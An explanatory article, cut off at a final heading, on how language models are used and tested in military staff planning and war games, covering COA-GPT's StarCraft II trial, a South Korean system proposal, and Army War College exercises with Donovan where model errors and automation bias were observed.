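# Generative AI in military war games and army staff planning: how the tools are used, trusted, tested and limited

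## What does a planning staff do, and where does a war game fit in?

Generative AI in military planning means using language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to help officers write plans, test them and play out imagined wars. Armed forces began to try this seriously in 2023, the U.S. Army more than most. The models look up doctrine, draft orders, propose plans, play an enemy commander and help umpires judge who would have won a battle. Most of the published evidence comes from small trials, usually written up by the people who ran them.

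Most users of these tools are staff officers. A staff gathers information, prepares plans and writes orders for a commander, who makes the decisions. A U.S. Army staff follows the military decision-making process, a fixed seven-step procedure that runs from receiving a mission to issuing an order.

### Seven steps from a port to a river

Suppose a brigade of 4,000 soldiers is unloading at a port. Its division orders it to defend a river line 90 kilometres inland and to be in position within 72 hours. This example follows the procedure in *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the Army office that collects experience from exercises and deployments. The Army has since revised its planning manual, most recently in November 2024, but officers writing in 2025 and 2026 still work with the same sequence of steps.

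The first step, receipt of mission, is mostly about allocating time. The staff collects maps, the division's order and its own standing procedures, and the executive officer, who runs the staff, divides up the available time. By an old rule of thumb, a headquarters keeps a third of that time and leaves two thirds to the units below, so this staff has 24 hours to plan. In a first warning order, it tells those units that they will defend near the river in three days and should start reconnaissance of the roads now.

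Mission analysis comes next, and the handbook divides it into 18 parts. The staff reads the division's order for the tasks it states (defend the river line) and those it only implies (clear the port, refuel on the way, protect the one highway bridge, keep refugees off the road). It studies the ground and the enemy, and it separates facts from assumptions. For example, the staff can only assume that the highway bridge will carry tanks until an engineer has looked at it. *MDMP & Risk* (Barton, 2025) advises staffs to list only assumptions that present a serious challenge or an opportunity. Barton, an Army major who teaches captains, also argues that the problem statement, the first risk estimate and the criteria for judging plans should contain the same few risks in three formats. In his worked example, an armoured battalion expects a counterattack thirty minutes after it starts to breach an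 obstacle, so a sensible test of any plan is whether it puts a hasty defence in place within that time. Mission analysis produces a mission statement (who, what, when, where and why, seldom how), the commander's intent and a second warning order.

In the third step, the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for the same mission. Under Plan A, the tanks take the highway and the lighter battalions take a hill road. Under Plan B, everyone takes the highway in one well-protected column. Each plan gets a short written statement and a sketch, and must be feasible in the time available, acceptable in its risks, suited to the commander's intent, clearly different from the other plans, and complete. The Center warns against the common mistake of developing one good plan and several throwaways. Staffs will be more tempted to do this when software can produce the throwaways for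 them.

The fourth step is course of action analysis, which soldiers call war-gaming. The staff gathers round a map and plays each plan through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The operations officer moves the brigade, the intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win, and the executive officer keeps time and stays neutral. For example, the lead tanks reach the highway bridge (action) and the enemy destroys it with missiles (reaction). The engineers will lay their own bridge (counteraction), but the staff notices that the bridging trucks are at the tail of the column, six hours behind, and moves them forward. It also writes a decision point into the plan. If the bridge is down by a certain hour, the commander must choose whether to send the tanks over the hills. Barton has staffs review their list of assumptions after every turn to find such points. The staff records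 the results in a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit does and when.

The staff compares the plans only in the fifth step, usually in a table of weighted scores. Suppose each plan scores 1 or 2 for speed, road safety and fuel, with 2 the better score. Plan A is faster, and Plan B is better on the other two counts. If speed counts double, the plans tie at six points each; if it counts triple, Plan A wins by eight to seven. The weights decide the result, which is a good reason to fix them during mission analysis, before anyone has a favourite plan.

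In the sixth step, the commander may approve a plan, change it or reject them all. If he produces a different plan, the staff war-games that one too. In the seventh step, the operations section puts together the order, while the other sections write annexes on their own subjects, such as fuel, artillery or signals. The staff then checks that these documents agree with one another and with the division's intent.

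### Two things called a war game

In the war game inside the planning process, staff members argue over their own plan to improve it, and nobody wins. In the other kind of war game, opposing teams make decisions in a simulated conflict, without real forces, and umpires decide the consequences. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, U.S. Army War College, 2025) describes one called Pacific Strategy, which is meant to give students practice rather than produce a plan for later use. Student teams fight over a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and each team's map shows only its own forces and the opposing forces it could realistically have found. Every turn ends with a briefing and a written plan, usually of five to ten pages, and the faculty works out what happens when the two sides carry out their plans.

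An article on AI "in war-gaming" may be about either kind. A tool for the first has to find the flaws in a plan, while one for the second has to produce outcomes that both teams will accept. Deciding what follows from the players' moves is called adjudication and is normally the umpires' work.

There are two long-established ways to adjudicate a war game. In the 1820s Lieutenant von Reisswitz presented the Prussian chief of staff with Kriegsspiel, a game in which umpires worked from charts and tables. This is rule-based or "rigid" adjudication. Players can check the result, and another umpire with the same tables and dice rolls would reach it too. But the bookkeeping is heavy, and Spahr and colleagues found that students in the College's own earlier games became preoccupied with the rules. Later Prussian officers threw out most of the tables and let an experienced director decide. This free-form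 adjudication is quick and can handle things that no table covers, such as an ally's hesitation, so it became common in political and strategic games. Its weakness is that it depends on the director's skill, and critics complained even then that there was "no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly".

Schuler's *War-Gaming* (2025), an opinion piece by an Army captain in the journal *Protection*, makes a modern version of this complaint. He writes that veterans of a given type of war used to correct a game's results from experience, but that the United States now has little experience of large-scale combat. He also could not find any casualty table that the Army has designated as its standard. Both the judgment and the tables are therefore weaker than they look. A language model used as an umpire belongs on the free-form side, however exact its figures, because the losses it reports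 have no tested model of combat behind them unless somebody connects it to a simulation or a set of rules.

### Hours at a brigade, months at a theater army

A battalion has hundreds of soldiers. Several battalions form a brigade, several brigades form a division, and several divisions form a corps. Above the corps is the theater army, which is responsible for land forces across a whole region.

The brigade staff in the example plans in hours. Its questions are about terrain and fire, such as which road to use, how many vehicles an hour the road can carry, and whether enemy guns can reach the crossing. It commands most of what it needs, and it can catch many of its mistakes by checking a map or a range table.

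Months before the same move, the theater army's planners had to secure the host government's permission to use the port, find ships, contract for dock labour, stock fuel inland and ask which neighbouring states would let convoys through. Other services, allies or civilian firms control much of this, so the planners have to negotiate in cases where a brigade would give orders. The U.S. Army War College's *AY25 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2024) is for planners at this level, in the joint commands and the service headquarters under them. Pacific Strategy illustrates how the pace changes between levels: its first day simulates six months of crisis, its second two months of war and its third 72 hours of fighting.

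A division sits between the two. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO means large-scale combat operations), describes three groups working at once. One controls the current fight, another refines the plan for the next, and a plans cell works on the one after that. A properly manned plans cell can complete the whole decision-making process in about two days.

A tool that does well at one level may do badly at another. An officer can check a proposed march route in minutes, but predicting whether an ally will open its ports takes political judgment, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed for months.

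### The software and its jobs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers train it further to follow instructions. It can produce a convincing timetable for the road to the river without having calculated one.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents, such as field manuals, the division's order and the road survey, and gives the model the passages that seem most relevant along with the question. The model can then base its answer on the brigade's own documents, if the search found the right ones.

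The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A large order with its annexes can run to hundreds of pages. Many current models can fit that much, but a theater army's files are far larger, so someone has to shorten or leave out whatever does not fit.

An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, often using other software. Given the brigade's mission, it might search the road survey, run a route planner, draft the order, find that one convoy would arrive late and start again. A hybrid system, which can also be an agent, joins a language model to software that calculates or applies fixed rules. For example, the route planner works out the arrival times and the model only writes them up.

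Armies give these tools seven main jobs:

- looking things up, such as the load limit of a bridge or the doctrine on river defence
- drafting warning orders, annexes and intelligence summaries
- proposing courses of action
- criticising plans, for instance by pointing out a doubtful assumption or the bridging trucks at the wrong end of the column
- playing roles: an enemy commander, an allied minister, a port authority
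- adjudicating, or helping the umpires to do so
- recording what the players or planners decided, and why

In Pacific Strategy, students used models to help write their plans. The faculty had a model compare the two sides' plans, recommend an outcome, build a timeline of events, estimate losses and draft the next intelligence report. They then edited its output. Most armies describe the officer as in charge when an officer and a model work together, an arrangement some writers call a centaur. However, people also tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgment, which is known as automation bias.

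### Why armies want them

The usual argument for using AI in staff planning is speed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, writes that the side that acts effectively first has the advantage, and that AI could help by quickly producing several courses of action and taking work off the staff. He is also wary of any method that reduces war to numbers.

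Planning staffs certainly have work they could be relieved of. According to Harrell, a division's plans cell has nine authorised posts and its future-operations cell five, and the Army's exercise observers see divisions go straight from developing a plan to choosing targets, without a war game. Schuler calls war gaming the "least understood" of the seven planning steps and says that units seldom practise it. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, describes battalion planners as young and inexperienced, often under leaders who have themselves rarely taught a staff to plan. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, also reports negative trends from the Army's training exercises. *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* argues that the single war-gaming session prescribed by doctrine is inadequate at any headquarters above a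 battalion.

Large war games are scarce for a different reason. They take so many people and so much preparation that, as Schuler notes, a unit cannot run them several times a quarter, which is how often a staff would need them for training. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), a brief from an advocacy group that wants Congress to fund a war-gaming centre, adds that American games are hard to replicate and that the Pentagon's archive is full of games that were only partly documented. A tool that drafts scenarios, speeds up the umpires' work and keeps records would help with these problems.

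It is less clear whether the staffs' trouble is of the same kind. Harrell rejects a lack of people as an excuse, since some divisions have more than 580 authorised posts. The planners exist, but they spend their time in their own sections, and software does not change that. Schuler wants the Army to war-game far more than it does now, but would rather it used paper maps and notebooks, because a staff that works out a result by hand has to understand why it came out that way.

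## How does a language model draft a course of action?

A language model can draft a course of action once someone has described the mission, terrain and forces in text or images and specified the format of the answer. Software combines these inputs with some doctrine into one long prompt. The model writes one or more plans, an officer picks one and comments on it, and the model revises it. Other software may then run the plan in a simulator.

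COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to draft courses of action (COAs). Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published the system's instructions and the results of a test in *COA-GPT*, so an outsider can follow almost every step. The system does the third step of the military decision-making process, developing candidate plans, and a small part of the fourth, analysing them.

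### From the mission to a list of commands

The commander first types in the mission and a short description of the terrain. In the test, the mission was to move all friendly forces from the west side of a river to the east over several bridges, destroy every hostile unit and seize an objective in the top right corner of the map. The terrain description included a river running from north to south, the names of four bridges and the coordinates of their exits. The simulator supplies a list of every unit on both sides, with its identification number, type (such as armour), allegiance and position. In one version of the system, the commander can also add a satellite image with the units marked on it. Without the image, the model's only information about the ground is the typed description, so it cannot account for a hill or ford that the description leaves out.

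The standing instructions tell the model to act as a commander's assistant and to give every friendly unit exactly one of two commands. The first sends the unit to a point on the map and has it fight whatever it meets on the way. The second sends it after a particular enemy unit.

The prompt contains very little doctrine. Five sentences name six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, without defining any of them. What the model writes about an envelopment therefore comes mostly from its general training. For COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich used general commercial models and put the doctrine in the prompt, a technique known as in-context learning, so a staff could change the doctrine by editing a paragraph. Gallitelli, who used COA-GPT as a case study, mistakenly describes its models as previously trained with doctrine.

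The model returns its answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Each plan has a name, an overview and a list of commands, one for each unit. The overview must explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. These are four of the five tests a staff applies to its own plans, but the model writes its explanation without calculating anything.

The overview can also describe actions that the commands cannot order. In a sample plan named Operation Multiple Bridges, the infantry gives covering fire while the aviation supports the crossing, but neither of the two commands can order covering fire or make one unit wait for another. A staff would work out that timing in its synchronization matrix, and COA-GPT's output has no equivalent.

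Before an officer reviews a plan, software turns the list into a picture, with blue arrows for movements and red arrows for attacks. The officer then comments in ordinary language. In Goecks and Waytowich's example, the first comment was to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit, and the model redrew the plan to do so. The second was to send only the scouts to the northern bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. The model made these changes too, and kept the aviation units on their earlier task.

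Once the officer approves the plan, the simulator runs it several times and reports a score and the losses. This reverses the Army's usual order, in which the staff war-games the plans before the commander chooses one. A staff could run the simulation earlier, and Goecks and Waytowich favour starting the analysis while the plans are still taking shape.

### The 2024 test

The simulator was StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game that AI researchers often use. The laboratory had adapted it to a scenario, Operation TigerClaw, in which an American task force attacks across a dry riverbed, the Thar Thar Wadi. The attackers had 16 units: nine armour, three mechanised infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one scout. The defenders had 17, including 12 mechanised infantry. The game's siege tanks, with adjusted speed, range and damage, stood in for Abrams tanks.

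The game's own software controlled the defenders. Their ground units moved to fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired at anything that came within range, while their aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

Goecks and Waytowich tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo for text alone and GPT-4 Vision for text with the map image. Both were preview versions that newer models have since replaced. The researchers tested each model with no comments, after one comment and after two, for a total of six variants. They used the same two comments every time. The model wrote five plans for each variant, and the simulator ran each plan ten times, giving 50 runs per variant. StarCraft II involves little chance, so most of the variation came from differences between the plans, and five is a better measure of each variant's sample size than 50.

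They compared the results with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, and of four AI agents from the laboratory's earlier work. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, had trained these agents by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error with points as the reward. Two of the agents also used a recording of one human game. These two began near the end of the recording, where little remained to be done, and moved to earlier starting points as they improved. Each agent trained on about 112,000 simulated battles.

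COA-GPT, with only text and no comments, scored higher on average than all four trained agents. The version given the map image merely matched them at first, so the image had no visible benefit, although the two versions also used different models. Comments raised average scores and made results more consistent. The best variant scored 3.4% below the human expert's average.

COA-GPT did worse on friendly losses. Its plans lost more units than the comparison methods did, even after both comments, while enemy losses were about the same as those the trained agents inflicted. Goecks and Waytowich show the losses in a chart and give no figures for them in the text. The 2022 work does give averages for the human demonstration and the trained agents:

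| Who commanded | Friendly units lost | Enemy units destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 |
| Agent with human recording, image input | 2.94 | 13.17 |
| Agent with human recording, unit data only | 10.66 | 13.08 |
| Agent without recording, image input | 13.57 | 15.02 |
| Agent without recording, unit data only | 11.22 | 12.33 |

Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more units because it gave each unit a single command at the start, whereas the human expert and the trained agents could issue new orders throughout the battle. A tank under COA-GPT's command kept driving towards its coordinates, or chasing its target, whatever happened around it.

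### What a good score is worth

Under the game's scoring rules, a plan can lose many units and still score well. It earns 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It loses 10 points for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back over a bridge. A tank that crosses, destroys one enemy vehicle and is then destroyed adds 10 points in total, while a tank that never leaves the west bank adds none.

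If all 16 attackers cross, destroy all 17 defenders and are then wiped out, they score 170 points under the published rule. The same victory without losses scores 330. Few commanders would regard the first result as half as good as the second. The rule gives no separate points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

Gallitelli compares this scoring to the American body count in Vietnam, where units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors. According to a study he cites, only 2% of American commanders thought the count an effective measure of success. He worries that a score for enemy losses will favour attrition over going round the enemy or exploiting a gap. *WARBENCH* (2026), which presents tests for language models in military decisions, makes the same objection and argues for testing whether models respect legal and ethical limits. TigerClaw's score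 does not include such limits, so a plan would not lose points for shelling a village.

The test also removed most of the uncertainty from the battle, because the prompt gave the exact position of every enemy unit. The brigade staff in the previous section would know some enemy positions, suspect others and miss a few. Gallitelli complains that COA-GPT's measures assume planners can see everything and every action has a clear effect. The enemy did not adapt either. An order to advance on two artillery units is much safer when those units don't move. Goecks and Waytowich call this enemy simplistic and plan to replace it with one that has intentions of its own.

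The two standard comments further complicate the result because they specify which units fight the enemy aircraft, which go to the northern bridge and where most of the remaining force attacks. This means that people wrote a large part of the plan. The higher scores after the comments are good evidence that the model can carry out a sound correction, but they do not show how well a tired operations officer would correct an unfamiliar plan.

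The claim about speed also needs qualifying, because Goecks and Waytowich did not time a staff planning the same mission, which would take a trial with officers. COA-GPT drafted plans in seconds, or in a few minutes with the commander's comments included, and the researchers compared this with the long training of the earlier agents. Their human expert played the game with a mouse and keyboard and did not write a plan.

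A general model with no training in the scenario produced commands for 16 units that the game could execute, and these scored at least as well as the commands of agents trained on 112,000 battles. A user would only need to change the prompt to plan for different terrain or forces, whereas the trained agents would need retraining. The design makes this flexibility plausible, but the published test used only one map and one set of forces.

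Gallitelli also warns of "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that suit the simulated world perfectly and fail in the real one. This danger was limited in 2024 because the model revised its plans using two fixed comments, not its scores. It becomes more serious when simulation results feed back into planning. *IFPV* (2026) proposes such a closed loop, in which software generates plans, tests them in a detailed simulation and uses the numerical results as feedback. The paper argues that earlier studies did not tie language models closely enough to realistic simulations and measurements. The loop could catch many bad plans, but it would also reward any plan that exploits a mistake in the simulator.

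### COA-GPT at Fort Irwin

The Army tried COA-GPT at Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, held at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The main public account is an Army Research Laboratory press release, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). By then the laboratory was treating COA-GPT as a testbed for studying how soldiers and AI plan together. It had developed the system with the Army directorate responsible for future command and control, in a partnership of more than four years.

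The clearest change since 2024 is in how officers tell the system what they want. An interface from Hyssos Tech lets leaders at several levels of command draw on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, considers it a major scientific hurdle to communicate intent to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems. Drawing might help because an officer can point to a bridge faster than giving its coordinates, which the comment about the northern bridge had to include in the 2024 test. Colleagues can also see which bridge the officer means. The system still has to interpret the drawing correctly, because a line on a military map may be a route, a boundary or a limit that troops must not cross.

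Marathe also describes a "plug-and-play architecture", which lets researchers swap components and test new AI capabilities without rebuilding the whole system. This is useful when models go out of date within months, but it also means that the COA-GPT of 2026 may share little with the version in the published test. The release does not name the language model that soldiers used at Fort Irwin, so the 2024 scores cannot be used to judge the current system.

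Most of the laboratory's remaining questions are about people. It wants to find out how generative AI changes a planning staff's traditional responsibilities, which mental skills planners will need most, and how best to organise the work. The system's managers say that it fits seamlessly into the way planners work, but these basic questions are still open.

Neither public version of the announcement includes planning times, the number of users, an assessment of the plans or any other measured result. The laboratory published the first version on 24 July, during the exercise, and DVIDS, the U.S. military's media distribution service, posted the same account on 29 July, the last day. The stated goal is to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds", but only the drafting could be that fast, and drafting is one of the seven steps in a staff's planning process.

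### A South Korean design with more specialised parts

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a much broader system that covers four planning stages, from mission analysis to the choice of a plan, and the intelligence work that supports them. Park is a lieutenant colonel at South Korea's defence ministry, Shim teaches at Inha University, and Kim works at the state's defence research agency. They argue that each stage needs its own method, partly because commanders must be able to trace how the system reached a recommendation. They report no experiments, so the comparison below is between their untested proposal and a system with one published test.

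| Stage | COA-GPT in the 2024 test | South Korean proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | The commander types the mission | A language model extracts it from the higher headquarters' order, and intelligence updates it |
| Defining the area | The commander describes it | Fixed rules |
| Terrain and weather | A short text, with a map image in one version | Vision software extracts map layers, and the system adds weather data |
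| Enemy positions | The game supplies all of them | Sensors and a generative network supply and estimate them |
| Enemy plans | None, since a script controls the enemy | The same kind of model that plans for friendly forces, trained on enemy doctrine |
| Developing plans | A language model | AI working from routes, enemy positions and available forces, with no commitment to a language model |
| Analysing plans | StarCraft II | An AI-based war-game simulation |
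| Choosing a plan | The officer chooses before the simulation | The simulation compares the plans, explainable AI gives reasons, and the commander decides |

The language model's role is clearest in mission analysis. An operation order is a text with standard headings, so a model can search it for the tasks the higher commander has set, their purpose and the tasks they imply. If the order is to seize an objective, the model might add that the unit must first secure the road leading to it. Park and colleagues want the most precision at this stage, because a mistake about the mission will spoil every plan that follows. Language-processing software would also handle spoken and written reports during the operation. Vision models would handle images and video, and recurrent neural networks, which suit sequential data, would handle continuous sensor readings.

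The biggest practical difference is that COA-GPT received a complete list of enemy positions, whereas the South Korean system would have to build one from incomplete information. It would start from the enemy's doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. It would fit that pattern to the terrain, then correct it as sensors found units. A generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that learns to produce realistic examples, would estimate where the unseen units are. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. Planners would need to remember which positions are estimates, since these may be wrong if the enemy departs from its doctrine.

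Park and colleagues are too confident about the next stage. They write that current AI can generate all possible courses of action from data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. If each of the 16 units in TigerClaw could take any of the four bridges, there would be more than four billion combinations, even ignoring timing and targets. A practical system has to pick out a few plans worth examining, and they do not specify how theirs would do it. They mention COA-GPT as a sign of what language models can offer at this stage.

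For the analysis, they want to replace today's rule-based simulations, which they consider too simple for a modern battlefield. The new simulation would play several friendly plans against the most likely enemy plan and estimate each friendly plan's chance of success and probable damage. Its AI models would learn from historical combat data and from plans judged best on the basis of doctrine and expert discussion. Those experts may have little experience of the kind of war in question, a problem Schuler raised about American war games.

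The simulation would also change with the level of command. For large formations, it would divide the map into squares or hexagons and give each unit a single number for its combat power. For a battalion or a company, it would show individual soldiers and weapons. Park and colleagues insist that units stay inside their assigned areas and that soldiers move in groups under their leaders, because a crowd of soldiers mixed together from several companies does not fight like a real force. COA-GPT's 16 separate commands contain no such groups or boundaries. Park and colleagues consider building a fully autonomous planner a significant challenge currently, and they leave the final decision to the commander.

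## What happened in the Army War College's war games?

Between late May and mid-July 2025, officers in three exercises at the U.S. Army War College planned with Donovan, a commercial system from Scale AI that can run a language model on a classified network. In May, the College's war-gamers found that Donovan could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or recall earlier exchanges. On 1 July, students working out a response to China left out Taiwan, and the model's answers did not remind them of it. On 18 July, a team adopted a plan from Donovan but lacked the resources to carry it out.

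The Army War College's games covered theater-level operations and national policy, whereas COA-GPT had moved 16 units around one riverbed. Officers rather than researchers typed the questions. Two earlier experiments led up to the games, one with the Marines in 2023 and one at the College in 2024.

### Hermes and the Marines, 2023

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes a planning exercise at the School of Advanced Warfighting, part of the Marine Corps University. Jensen taught at the school, and Tadross managed Scale AI's defence and intelligence accounts. Student teams had to decide which military operations, activities and investments across a theater would deter an adversary without a war. Volunteers from Scale AI created Hermes by loading a language model with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence.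 Jensen and Tadross call Hermes an experimental model, but their description fits retrieval-augmented generation at least as well as it fits new training.

The volunteers first taught the students how the model used its documents and how to question it. During the exercise, the design team logged the questions, talked informally with the students and adjusted Hermes as they went. Many of the questions were about economics and politics, because the scenario stopped short of war. Teams looked for openings for military activity by asking about trade links across a region, then about election dates or Chinese infrastructure projects in a single country. They also asked about the enemy, from "What is a joint blockade?" to how a given country uses its diesel submarines. The answers helped them write the enemy's courses of action.

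Jensen and Tadross judged Hermes outstanding on questions of doctrine. They also wrote that language models tend to struggle with distances and counting, two years before the War College reported a similar weakness in Donovan. One of them worked for the company that built Hermes, so this admission is more persuasive than the praise. They don't say how many students took part, give scores for the answers, or mention a team that planned without Hermes, and they call the pilot only illustrative.

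They wanted later versions to include historical case studies, military map symbols and a classified version containing all American war plans. Donovan partly met the last request by running on a classified network, but no public account lists which war plans it held, if any.

### The strategic advisor, 2024

The War College began with a different kind of system, which William Barry, its professor of emerging technology, had spent ten years developing and called an artificial-intelligence-enabled strategic advisor. In 2024 he used it in a seminar, and the College also used it in a war game. *Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), an article by Barry and Blair Wilcox, an Army strategist at the College, describes both uses in the College's online journal War Room. It opens with six planners at the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa who had to propose where to put forces along NATO's eastern flank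 in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They sometimes had only a map and what they already knew, and their first recommendations were often informed guesses.

Barry and Wilcox stress that the advisor was a hybrid system, not a generative one. Barry had limited it with an ethical framework based on the laws of war, so that it could advise on the use of force. They say commercial generative systems cannot recommend harm to people. They do not explain what each part of the system did, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given answer came from a calculation or from a prediction of likely text.

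In the seminar's first lesson, Barry hid the advisor behind a laptop screen and consulted it quietly. Several students called his advantage unfair. By the third lesson, they demanded to see it, and it was given its own monitor for the remaining 27 hours of class. At the end of a later lesson, the instructor asked it for the day's three main points. It answered in about five seconds, drawing two of the points from the class discussion. While writing them on the whiteboard, the instructor noticed that two principles were missing and another needed clarifying.

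Barry and Wilcox present this as a breakthrough in human-machine thinking. A simpler reading is that the advisor gave an incomplete answer and an expert was there to complete it. The instructor said students could learn from criticising the advisor's answers, "even when it's wrong on a point or two".

The war game was part of a course for future commanders of land forces. Twenty-three two-star generals had to allocate resources during a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One of them asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective, in a column with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The advisor said about six hours and suggested ways to ease the move, which prompted a Marine officer to propose a change to the plan.

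The War Room article omits the distance, the speed, the number of vehicles and whether anyone checked the answer. If the battalion had 100 vehicles, each eight metres long, with 20-metre gaps between them, the column would be roughly 2.8 kilometres long. At 30 kilometres an hour, its last vehicle would arrive less than six minutes after the first. Nearly all of the six hours would therefore be travel time, which at that speed implies a journey of about 180 kilometres. Checking the answer would have been a fair test of the machine, and an officer with a map could have done it in minutes.

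### A week with US Army North

The first game with Donovan lasted a week in late May 2025. The players were staff officers from US Army North, then the theater army responsible for defending the American homeland, and they worked at the secret classification level. War-gamers from the College's Center for Strategic Leadership brought Donovan into the game. Barry and Wilcox described the game in an issue paper, *Centaur in Training* (2025). The details here come from two later articles that cite this paper, each by Wilcox and a different colleague.

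*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that the war-gamers identified three critical deficits. Its summary mentions calculation, geography and a procurement system that kept the vendor from fixing faults, then mentions memory a paragraph later. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) lists the three as calculation, geography and memory, which is clearer because all three are faults of the software.

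**Calculation.** When a planner asked for a movement time, Donovan estimated it from the material it had instead of calculating it. A movement table shows when each unit leaves, passes each checkpoint and arrives. If the first convoy's time is wrong by an hour, every convoy waiting for the same road will be late as well.

Donovan could not reason reliably about where things were relative to one another, which made its movement tables even worse. These errors can be much larger for a theater army, which moves forces across a continent or an ocean, than for a brigade moving along a 90-kilometre road.

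Donovan had no reliable long-term memory beyond its context window and did not recall earlier exchanges unless users managed this themselves. In a week-long game, planners on Thursday depend on assumptions they made on Monday, so somebody has to notice if the system has lost those assumptions and enter them again.

Neither article reports how many questions the planners asked, how many answers were wrong or how far off they were. The articles also leave out the number of players, the scenario, the rules for using Donovan, the language model inside it and the result of the game. They mention nothing that Donovan did well, though a week of use by a theater staff must have produced some useful answers. They do establish that experienced war-gamers did not trust this tool, as it was then set up, with work that a staff does every day.

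Wilcox and Metcalf argue more broadly that a model that cannot do these tasks reliably one at a time should not be trusted to string them together as an agent. Their argument is strong against an agent that relies on a language model for everything, but weaker against a hybrid system.

The programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay for improvements, and Wilcox and Pfaff report that Donovan's performance did not improve. The officers who used it in July therefore probably had much the same tool.

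### A crisis without Taiwan

On 1 July 2025, Army officers on the basic course for strategists took part in a national security crisis exercise. They had to develop American policy positions in response to a simulated Chinese cyberattack on the United States. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation.

The lead facilitator then said that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan and the interests of the wider region ever since the island stopped being a popular topic in the news. This class had left them out too. The omission mattered because the United States and China could not settle such a crisis by themselves. If Washington retaliated against Chinese networks, for example, Beijing might respond by putting pressure on Taiwan, and a policy paper should cover what would happen next.

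Donovan's output never mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the scenario or the students' papers. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such models cannot reason about the unprecedented, but one omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They do not report that anyone asked Donovan what the proposal had missed or which other governments it would affect. The criticism is partly fair, because a good human adviser might have mentioned Taiwan without being asked. But the exercise tested what the model offered unprompted, and a staff could ask it those questions directly.

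The facilitator's remark also suggests that earlier classes had made the same mistake, so Donovan may not have caused the students' oversight. The students probably already had this blind spot, and Donovan did not correct it.

Wilcox and Metcalf later use these students as a warning against treating a model's output as authoritative from the start. That does not fit well with their own account, in which the students moved a long way from the model's first recommendation. The students rejected its level of aggression but left out the same subject it had. An officer can see that a proposal is too aggressive by reading it, but a missing subject is harder to notice because nothing in the text points to it.

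### "The machine said it was okay"

On 18 July 2025, during a course for theater army staff officers, the College ran a game about Asia and the Pacific, the region assigned to the theater army US Army Pacific. One team had Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of their earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset. The players were working on operational design, in which planners define the problem and choose a general approach before writing detailed courses of action.

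The organisers allowed the team to use Donovan early in the game, and the players immediately asked it for solutions. Its first recommendation looked sound but did not account for the team's limited resources. Wilcox and Metcalf do not say which resources were short. Such a plan might, for example, send the same transport ships to two ports in the same week and still read well, because each paragraph would make sense by itself.

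The team built its plan on the recommendation. About thirty minutes into play, the players realised that they could not carry it out. One of them defended it anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team delayed the changes it needed and, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, nearly lost the game as a result.

Wilcox and Metcalf think anchoring kept the team close to the first plan it saw, and automation bias led one player to defer to the machine after the flaw was found. The evidence for anchoring is stronger because it affected what the whole team did. The evidence for automation bias is a single remark by one player, while the others had found the flaw and acknowledged it. The remark is six words long and quoted without context, so it could also have been an excuse for not having checked the plan.

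The thirty minutes are also hard to interpret. Wilcox and Metcalf do not give the length of the game, so it is unclear how much of it half an hour took up. They do not report what the opposing side used or who won, though "nearly" implies that the team avoided defeat. Most importantly, no second team played the same problem without Donovan. People also become attached to bad first plans when a colonel proposes them, so only a comparison could show whether Donovan made the attachment worse.

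The game also informally tested a rule that officers should think first and use AI later. The team still adopted Donovan's plan. This may mean that the rule does not work, or that the organisers lifted the restriction too soon, before the players had their own approach to compare with Donovan's. Wilcox and Metcalf still recommend the rule. They also want officers to see models fail in training, as the July team did, before relying on them in real planning.

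### A small group of witnesses

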